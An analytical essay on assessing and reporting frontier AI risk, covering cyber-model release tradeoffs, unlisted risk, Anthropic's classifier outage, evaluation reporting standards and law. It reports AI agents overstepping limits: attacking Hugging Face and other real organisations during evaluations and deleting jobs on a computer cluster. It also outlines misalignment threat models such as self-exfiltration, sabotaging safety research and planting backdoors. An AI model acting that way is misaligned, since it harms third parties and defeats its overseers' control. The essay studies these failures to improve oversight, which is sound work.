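### What defenders gain

OpenAI's main argument for releasing cyber models is that attackers will get similar tools anyway. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says defenders' time to prepare is shrinking, so trusted ones should have the best models before attackers use AI at scale.

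Defenders have already used AI models to find and fix real flaws. GPT-6 Cyber identified 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The best example, though smaller, is in OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which reports that the Polish agency CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of a widely used brand of router. The agency also confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes prevented attacks it had already observed. OpenAI has an interest in reporting such successes, but the agency could check this one directly.

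Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the maker fixes it and users install the update. GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. OpenAI had sent developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, but accounts differ on how many flaws the developers had fixed by the launch. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a report that the whole search cost $1.2 million, which works out at less than $1,300 per exploit. That is cheap both for a company defending Linux and for a criminal who gets hold of a similar model.

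An estimate of harm alone isn't enough to decide whether to release such a model, because it leaves out the attacks that defenders would prevent. The numbers below are invented.

| Release decision | Serious breaches added per year | Serious breaches prevented per year | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted defenders only | 5 | 40 | 35 fewer |
| Everyone, with safeguards | 15 | 55 | 40 fewer |
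| Everyone, without safeguards | 90 | 60 | 30 more |

An assessor who looked only at the breaches added would keep the model private, although two other options would leave the world safer. The best option also depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If attackers got past them twice as often, a safeguarded public release would add 30 breaches and its net benefit would fall to 25, so releasing the model only to vetted defenders would be better.

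A good net result can still be unfair if large software companies get most of the protection while small businesses that update their computers late suffer most of the new attacks. Restrictions also hinder defenders. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Their complaint is strongest where those open models are nearly as capable as the restricted ones.

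### What the cyber evidence supports

An overall risk estimate is more likely to justify a release in cyber than in biology, but developers would have to publish a different kind of estimate. A Critical rating describes a model's ability, so nobody can check it against the number of breaches that follow. Before a release, a developer could instead forecast how many serious misuse cases it will detect in the first three months, then report how many it found. A series of accurate forecasts would give outsiders some reason to trust the next one, even if the developer did not name a specific pathway to harm.

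Until developers have such a record, the evidence best supports naming harm pathways. The tests that led OpenAI to its Critical rating concern software flaws, while many of the attackers Anthropic caught relied on stolen credentials and software that AI could rebuild faster than defenders could block it. A developer that had named those pathways would have known to test its safeguards against them.

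There is also a good case for sharing some details only with reviewers, at least until users have installed a fix. Before the release, a reviewer with early access could also compare what OpenAI and Irregular each meant by "hardened".

The precautionary view is most convincing when a restriction is narrow. OpenAI had enough evidence to block exploit creation without knowing which exploit an attacker would want, but it would have needed much more to justify withholding Astra from everyone, including defenders.

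## How much risk lies outside the pathways that assessors list

Many of the attackers Anthropic caught in 2026 used methods that developers' cyber thresholds barely cover. Any list of pathways will have gaps like this, and the risk from the missing pathways is the unlisted risk, *U*. An assessor can roughly estimate how much *U* matters and check whether earlier assessments left out anything important, but can't measure *U* by studying the listed pathways more closely.

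### Why a very low estimate is hard to believe

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The actual risk also includes the chance that the argument is wrong:

$$\text{actual risk} = (1 - f)\,s + f\,w$$

Here *f* is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, *s* is the risk of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and *w* is the risk if it is flawed. A safety report provides only *s*. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and halving the published figure would barely change the total.

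The same reasoning applies to a missing pathway. Suppose the listed pathways carry a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and there is a 1% chance that the assessor has missed a pathway with a yearly risk of 1 in 100:

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} + \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{11}{100{,}000}$$

Of the total risk of 11 in 100,000, 10 in 100,000 comes from the pathway that may not exist. A safeguard that removed all the listed risk would lower the total only to 10 in 100,000, while a review that halved the chance of a missing pathway would lower it to 6 in 100,000. The missing pathway would make up a smaller share of the total if the listed risk were larger.

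| Listed risk | Total with the same allowance for a missing pathway | Total divided by listed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.01 in 100 | 1.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 in 100,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,001 in 10 million | 1,001 |

Unlisted risk therefore matters most when a developer claims that the risk is very low. As an extreme example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be nearly that sure that the argument behind such a figure contains no mistake.

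Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into errors of calculation, of modelling and of the underlying theory. METR found a calculation error in Anthropic's February assessment when it learned that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a modelling error. They ignored the energy that one form of lithium would add, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin relied on an incomplete theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay helps to heat the planet.

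The rate of serious flaws in safety arguments is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospitals get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such errors can kill patients. A developer's risk assessment is longer than most papers and covers a newer subject, so a flaw rate below 1% would be surprising.

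One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the real risk is lower. Five years after an American particle collider began running, two researchers found a gap in the argument of its safety report. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was 1 in a trillion a year, far below the original 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues reply that when a stated risk is already close to zero, nearly every other possible value is higher. That is generally right, but the collider case shows that a flaw doesn't prove there was a danger.

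Another objection, that the argument would forbid everything, seems mistaken. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster. The two possibilities therefore cancel out, which is not true of releasing a model that gives expert-level answers about virology.

Assessors can reduce the risk from a flawed argument by using several independent ones. The physicists who studied the collider in Geneva argued that any black holes it produced would quickly decay, and that stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge. They also argued that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. This third argument matters only if the other two fail. A developer can likewise argue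 that its classifiers block dangerous answers and that an attacker who got past them would still need weeks of help. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident that tested this combination.

### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

Anthropic's February verdict on known weapons relied on the classifiers as the main safeguard. But the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, from May 2025, when it first deployed models with them, until April 2026. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

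A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the system neither recorded suspicious messages nor sent them for review. Anthropic wrote that many of the outside vendors that had vetted the contractors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". The company thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

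Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these and red-teaming exercises another 378, leaving 62. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations whose content could have both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

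Anthropic did not read most of the red-teaming transcripts, where an attacker working as a red-teamer would have been easiest to miss. If one of the 378 transcripts was malicious, a random sample of 30 had only an 8% chance of including it. If the attacker had needed repeated help and left 20 malicious transcripts, the sample would have had about an 80% chance of including at least one. The review is therefore much better evidence against a long project than against one useful conversation, provided that Sonnet 5 flagged the right transcripts.

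Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The argument that an attacker would need weeks of help therefore still offered some reassurance after the classifier argument failed. Logging, however, could not make up for the loss of blocking, because the same flag disabled both.

Anthropic wrote that the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The assessment had listed eight ways to get a model's help despite the safeguards. One was redacted, but it cannot have been the platforms. Anthropic therefore changed its verdict on the February risk from "very low" to "low", or "low but not negligible" as reported in Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). It was right to revise the verdict even though it found no misuse, because the platforms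 had added to the risk whether or not anyone exploited them.

The discovery also led Anthropic to see "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Even after a problem is fixed, it remains evidence about the company's checks. Suppose Anthropic had thought it equally likely that its checks were good, missing 5% of major gaps, or poor, missing 50%. After learning that they had missed a major gap, it should put the chance that they are poor at about 91%. Its estimate of the chance that they would miss the next major gap should rise from about 28% to 46%.

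A second incident on the same platforms supports this reasoning. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without any blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the route had been open for several weeks. In his commentary on the August assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz was troubled both by the mistakes and by how long such mistakes often last and how many people they affect.

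### Models that attacked real organisations during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had attacked three real organisations during tests. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to the company about these incidents in August.

The number of incidents later rose to four. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four occurred in evaluations that the same outside partner had built, and the test environment had accidentally misled the models. The incidents therefore had a common cause, so counting them as four independent failures would overstate how often such failures happen.

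According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions in an evaluation. Three attacks in that many occasions is a rate of about 1 in 47,000. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with safeguards off and deliberate internet access. Models acted against real targets in ten of these runs, or about 1 in 12, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. Of the 19 actions in those ten runs, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was almost 4,000 times higher than in Anthropic's own tests, so neither rate is a good guide to what will happen under different conditions.

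Anthropic's earlier assessments apparently did not list this pathway. Its threat model for misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intend, covers models that tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from the inside. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the eight pathways in the August assessment, including sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors for future models and undermining decisions within governments. Mowshowitz recognised the list from before. The closest entry is "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model copies itself to outside computers, but a model can attack a company while trying to complete a test without copying itself.

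Anthropic separately assesses the risk of naturally emerging misalignment outside the eight pathways and calls it low, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the argument is essentially that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and these eight were the best it could come up with. Mowshowitz objects that showing these eight are safe proves little about the others, because Anthropic designed its protections with the eight in mind.

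The July incidents came closer to testing Anthropic's list of pathways on cases its writers had not seen, and the list covered them poorly. This shows that trying hard to think of pathways is weak evidence that none are missing. It doesn't show that the unlisted risk is catastrophic, since the attacks did limited damage and Anthropic's threat model concerns much worse outcomes.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of such incidents, while noting that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. This in effect added an allowance for unlisted risk. Claude disclosed in its review of the section that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about the increase. Some disagreement is to be expected when neither rating is defined numerically and no rule sets the size of the allowance.

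Routine monitoring could not reliably find the missing pathways either. According to the security blogger, all the incidents behind the higher rating happened in a type of traffic of which Anthropic sampled only 0.2%. At that rate, an incident would have to leave about 350 separate records to have an even chance of appearing in the sample. Several of Anthropic's recent failures came to light in other ways.

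| What went wrong | How Anthropic found out |
|---|---|
| Contractors used a key to reach models outside their assigned work | An outside tip |
| Models attacked real organisations during evaluations | A search of old transcripts, prompted by events at OpenAI |
| An agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive computer cluster | The deletion itself |
| Training data included transcripts that Anthropic had meant to exclude | An investigation into a newer model's behaviour |

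### Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle

Nuclear engineers have dealt with unlisted risks for half a century. In its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combined the failure rates of equipment and operators to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. This method, called *probabilistic risk assessment*, has a completeness problem because nobody can prove that the analysts thought of every sequence of failures. A review panel appointed by the Commission endorsed the method in 1978 but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

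Accidents have exposed some of the gaps in nuclear risk assessments. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks, and the fire disabled many safety systems at once. Risk assessments had typically considered one reactor at a time, but in 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima. Assessors can still use an incomplete list to identify where an accident is likely to start. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was less of a surprise because the 1975 study had already drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes.

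Decades of operation have not settled whether the 1975 figure was right. US power reactors have since run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown was about 20%, so the record fits both that estimate and a considerably higher one. Regulators therefore also require protections that don't depend on the analysts' list, such as a containment building, which limits the release of radioactive material whatever damaged the core.

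The Space Shuttle provides a clearer test because we can compare the risk estimates with its flight record. Before the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Richard Feynman publicised the difference after serving on the commission that investigated the accident. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, a rate of about 1 in 68.

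Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If the early figure is right, NASA had about an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last without losing a shuttle. NASA may have been lucky, or the revised figure may be somewhat too high, but either way the managers' estimate was wrong by a factor of thousands. A few months without a known AI disaster could make a dangerous model look safe, as the run of safe flights did for the shuttle.

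Some of the missing risk came from hazards that NASA knew about. The type of seal that failed on *Challenger* had shown damage on earlier flights. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank many times before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. NASA's later safety guidance therefore recommends a margin for *unknown* hazards, which are missing from the calculation, and *underappreciated* ones, which are included with too low a probability or too little harm. Engineers set a limit for the total risk, then require the calculated risk to be below it by at least the margin.

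For example, suppose the limit is a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew, and similar vehicles have turned out to be four times as dangerous as engineers first calculated. The calculated risk of the new vehicle must then be no more than 1 in 400. To find that factor of four, engineers need estimates from before each vehicle flew and a record of what happened later, preferably for several vehicles. They also need many flights, because even two losses in 135 flights are compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

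*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment in public debates, points out that the *Challenger* engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. It argues that AI differs only in degree, since people who can't avoid a decision have to use rough expert judgements. That is a good reason to estimate AI risk despite the poor data, but it doesn't provide a margin. NASA could compare its forecasts with 135 flights, whereas AI developers have no series of AI-assisted epidemics to compare their biological forecasts with.

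### Making an allowance for unlisted risk

Developers could base part of the allowance on their records of how often their safeguards fail. For about 11 of the 14 months between May 2025 and mid-July 2026, a large group of people had access to Anthropic's models without biological classifiers. An assessor who assumed in February 2026 that there was some such gap would have been correct. A failure rate estimated from one long incident is unreliable, but using it is still better than assuming that the safeguards always run.

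More incident counts would help in estimating this risk. In a follow-up letter in September, Casar complained that Anthropic had not answered his question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. That number would measure how often one kind of protection fails, but not how often a failure leads to serious harm.

Two teams working independently can also estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Suppose a developer's team finds ten weaknesses and an outside team finds eight, four of which are also on the developer's list. The outside team found four of the developer's ten, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all weaknesses. If its eight are 40% of the total, there are 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain unfound. The true number missed is probably higher, because both teams are likely to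 find the obvious weaknesses and miss the subtle ones.

A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This supports confidential review, as long as reviewers search for gaps themselves, because a reviewer who only checks the developer's list of pathways will miss any that the developer left out.

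People who think an overall estimate is enough can accept all of this, since the total was supposed to include *U*. But the developer has to state how large its allowance for *U* is and what evidence it is based on. Anthropic's February verdict included no such allowance, and one overlooked setting changed it. A forecasting survey about epidemics from any human cause is better in this respect because it covers pathways that nobody has listed, although the forecasters may still underestimate them.

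Unlisted risk is equally a problem for people who want developers to name pathways. Anthropic's February list of access routes was unusually detailed but still omitted 50,000 people. The detail did make the error easier to correct, because Anthropic could identify what it had left out and which premise still held.

There is some support for the precautionary view, but the allowance for unlisted risks can't be so large that no model would pass. Withholding a model also causes harms that assessors don't list. The allowance should be larger for a model with new abilities, or one whose weights the developer can't withdraw after release, and smaller for one that closely resembles models people have used for years.

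Even a reasoned allowance can leave a decision in doubt. In the example at the start, the developer's limit was 10 in 100,000. It would release the model if it counted only the listed risk of 1 in 100,000, but hold it back if it used the total of 11 in 100,000. Lowering the estimated chance of a missing pathway from 1% to 0.9% would bring the total down to the limit. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so a developer this close to its limit should add a safeguard that works against many pathways before it releases the model.

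## What reporting standards let an outsider check

A developer's allowance for unlisted risks depends on judgements that outsiders can question only if the developer publishes them. Much of the information outsiders need would not help an attacker. Without identifying a pathogen or explaining a laboratory step, a developer can disclose how many questions a test had, how well experts did on it, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and what score would have changed the decision.

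### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned such details into a checklist of 28 criteria, in six groups, for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and type of misuse behind the test, the scores that would suggest a dangerous ability is present or absent, and a sample question | Readers can judge whether the test bears on the danger |
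| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, how grading worked and whether graders agreed | A faulty answer key or an easy format can distort the score |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards that were active and the methods used to get the model's best performance | A weak attempt makes a model look safer than it is |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions | Developers find it harder to publish only the favourable results |
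| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did and under what conditions, or another comparison and the reason for using it | A score of 60% means little on its own |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it, what would have overturned it, expected improvements, time for review and any disagreements | Readers can see how the results led to the decision |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no single test has to meet all 28. Reviewers grade each test separately, except on interpretation, which they can grade once for the whole report. A developer earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for providing only the stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. For example, a developer earns half a point for saying that its graders largely agreed, and the full point if it also gives a statistic for their agreement.

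McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. This strict standard makes sense because one omission can matter more than the rest of the report. For example, 23 criteria apply to a test with human graders and a human baseline. A developer could satisfy 22 of them and score 96% without saying what result would have changed its decision.

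A broad scorecard can hide missing information about specific hazards more easily than a narrow one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) proposes a 100-point scorecard for model documentation in general. It gives 5 points to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk and 4 to risk mitigations, so a developer could omit both subjects and still score 91.

Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for withholding a sensitive detail if it shares the detail confidentially with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. The developer can also black out the dangerous parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is.

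### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
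|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Finding errors in laboratory protocols, with open-ended answers | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | A set of biology research tasks (Anthropic's best-reported test) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions and questions on hazardous knowledge (Google DeepMind's best-reported tests) | 5 of 19 |

Together, the developers' reports met more of the criteria than any single report did. Reed and colleagues' summary has 23 criteria, apparently because it combines some of the alternatives. Sixteen of these were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals, so each company could have improved its report by adopting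 what the others did.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete statement of what would have overturned a conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine to change its overall verdict.

Some of the omissions affected how a reader would understand the results. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on virology questions, using a format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models on a harder format, which requires picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier format had hidden. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out later, but it could have warned readers that the format might matter.

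Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. Their comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

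Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might grade the reports differently, but they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before publishing.

Developers' 2026 publications show uneven progress on the same points. Meta's report on Code World Model links its biological tests to two outcomes: the spread of medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and the spread of high-impact weapons to highly skilled people. Meta also warns that giving models good tools can mask differences between them. STREAM's threat relevance criteria call for roughly this information.

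*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, unlike earlier versions, does not specify in advance which evaluation results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote of its lower threshold, CB-1, that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes" it. This is candid about the uncertainty, but it does not give readers a result they could check.

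Reports on open-weight models often make comparisons hard to check. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a survey of 40 such reports on all kinds of performance, found that 22 used at least some comparison scores from other reports. Developers reran the other models under the same conditions for only eight reports, and only eight reports included any third-party evaluation. A developer that justifies a release by arguing that its model is no more dangerous than existing ones needs scores from the same test under the same settings, because an apparent difference from copied scores may come from how the models were tested.

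### Filling in a bare verdict

A developer might report only that its model "did not cross the threshold" for help with known biological weapons. When combined into one report, McCaslin and colleagues' sample passages about an imaginary model show how much each added item can change a reader's interpretation of that sentence.

The developer first adds the *threat relevance*, explaining that it is worried about a small group with no more than undergraduate science degrees and about $15,000, who are trying to make a known agent but get stuck on specialised laboratory techniques. The test therefore asks the model to troubleshoot virology experiments. From this, a reader knows that the verdict concerns novices and laboratory advice, and that the test provides no evidence about a state programme or obtaining materials.

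The human baseline was 62%, the average for fifteen experts with doctorates who had internet access but no AI help. The model averaged 47.3%. The verdict looks well supported so far.

The account of *elicitation effort* makes it look weaker, because the developer tested the model in three ways.

| Testing condition | Average score (95% confidence interval) | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% (42.1% to 52.5%) | 68.8% |
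| With extra scaffolding | 52.6% (47.9% to 57.3%) | 71.2% |
| With extra scaffolding, higher resource limits and the best of five answers | 63.7% (58.9% to 68.5%) | 81.9% |

With the most effort, the model did slightly better than the experts. If a developer had published only the first row, the score would have been accurate but would have misled readers about what a determined user could get from the model.

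The uncertainty also matters. Before the test, the developer had told an outside party that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacked expert-level troubleshooting skill, while a higher score would call for more tests. The interval in the first row is entirely below 60%, but the one in the last row extends from below 60% to above it. The developer therefore also has to say in advance which testing condition the 60% applies to, because otherwise it could choose the condition after seeing the scores.

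Finally, the developer states what result would have changed the decision. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the risk rating goes up if at least three of five conditions hold. Three of the conditions are that the model beats the experts' average on two or more benchmarks, that it raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points, and that testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. The other two concern threat scenarios tested internally and the judgement of an expert panel.

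A single score of 63.7% would not change the rating under this rule, so the verdict may still be right. But a reader can now see what the verdict depends on. If another team later finds that the model raises novices' success by 35 points, the reader will know that one more condition is met and can ask the developer how many were met already.

The completed version names no agent and describes no procedure. It can also be short. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria when they wrote their samples.

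### A well-reported test of the wrong thing

A developer can report every detail of a test that is a poor measure of the danger. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", and they write that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

In the o3 report, OpenAI documented its test on laboratory protocols better than its long-form questions on biological risk. But the protocol test was probably less informative because, as Epoch AI points out, attackers can look up published protocols. If developers compete for high STREAM scores, they may prefer simple benchmarks that are easy to describe.

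The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks. STREAM states that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or human uplift studies, which usually provide stronger evidence. It offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Under that guidance, developers should explain how they chose the task and what its limitations are.

Good reporting at least helps readers notice an irrelevant test. A sample question and a description of the attacker are often enough for a biologist to see that the skill being tested would not help that attacker. Without them, the biologist has only the test's name and a percentage.

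A missing test is harder to notice. STREAM's criteria mostly apply to tests the developer ran, so a developer loses no points for a pathway it didn't test. Developers could fix this by publishing a list of the broad pathways they considered and the tests for each, with a blank where there are none. A reader could then see, for example, that a developer had four tests of laboratory knowledge and none of help with organising an attack.

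A checklist also cannot detect dishonesty, because a company could describe a rigged test in great detail. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Tests by outsiders, such as SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, protect against this better than any reporting standard.

### Safeguards that change after release

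Developers now release models that they say would be dangerous without safeguards, so readers also need to know how well those safeguards work. STREAM covers which safeguards were active during a capability test but doesn't set a standard for testing the safeguards themselves. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in June 2026, says there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them across models.

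In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) measured whether models refuse the right questions. Their benchmark has 398 high-risk prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 harmless or borderline prompts that it should answer. They ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. In July they retested four leading models first tested in May.

| Model | High-risk prompts refused, May | High-risk prompts refused, 2 July |
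|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

The prompts and grading were the same in May and July. GPT-5.5 answered about a third of the high-risk prompts in May and nearly half in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved because a filter outside the model began blocking requests. That filter accounted for none of its refusals in May and nearly all of them in July. A reader still relying on the May results in July would have overestimated the risk from one model and underestimated it from two others.

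SecureBio, where Marshall and most of her colleagues work, now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later, so the share of high-risk prompts it answered nearly doubled. In the week to 5 November, the share of harmless and borderline prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused about 99% of the high-risk ones. Anthropic had evidently made its safeguards more precise without weakening them on this test. Developers therefore have good reasons to change safeguards after release, but their launch reports go out of date when they do.

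One model name can also cover different versions. In August, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT but kept the July versions in two other products, so its system card had to distinguish them by month. A result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" is hard to interpret unless the tester gives the version and the date.

These refusal rates are not estimates of risk. The test counts an answer as a failure if it gives the substance of what the user asked for, even if the answer is incomplete or wrong, and it does not measure how much an attacker would gain. Each prompt is a single message, so the results don't show what a persistent user could extract over a long conversation.

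The way a developer reports a refusal score also matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows good practice by giving the number of prompts, the grading method and the test's limitations. It also gives the score itself, 64.6%, which shows that Beam failed to refuse more than a third of the time. Beam's ranking, second of the 13 models compared, would have been much more reassuring on its own.

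BioTIER also shows that researchers can publish a serious weakness without helping attackers exploit it. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every question on one high-risk theme, which the paper identifies only as "CA-1". Even among the four models that refused most reliably, this theme accounted for more than 40% of the failures. The public can see roughly how large the gap is and that nearly every developer shares it, while developers who use the benchmark can find out what to fix.

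### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) to assess and reduce biological risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply. *AI Act Documents* includes a statement from the safety chapter's drafters that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations.

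The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to requiring named pathways to harm. Signatories develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and set criteria in advance for how much risk they will accept, with a safety margin for uncertainty. They then explain to the EU's AI Office why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The AI Office should therefore receive some account of how harm could happen, although signatories largely decide how detailed it is. The public gets a summary at most. The Code also states that adherence to it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the law.

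California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, but developers don't have to name a pathway within that class of harm. They may remove text to protect public safety or trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to bring it closer to SB 53, also relies on published safety frameworks and doesn't require developers to name a pathway for each release.

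A developer could probably satisfy either state law with a summary that failed most of STREAM's criteria. The European rules require more, but the AI Office may struggle to compare what it receives. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, finds that providers use different methods, baselines and formats. It also finds that they give less consistent attention to versions for trusted customers than to the public product, and that regulators can see little of how providers respond to new biological findings.

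GovAI's nine recommendations include testing the biological risks of trusted-access versions, reporting how well safeguards resist misuse, and setting up monitoring and incident reporting after release. Regular monitoring could reveal changes like the one in GPT-5.5, which the launch report could not have included.

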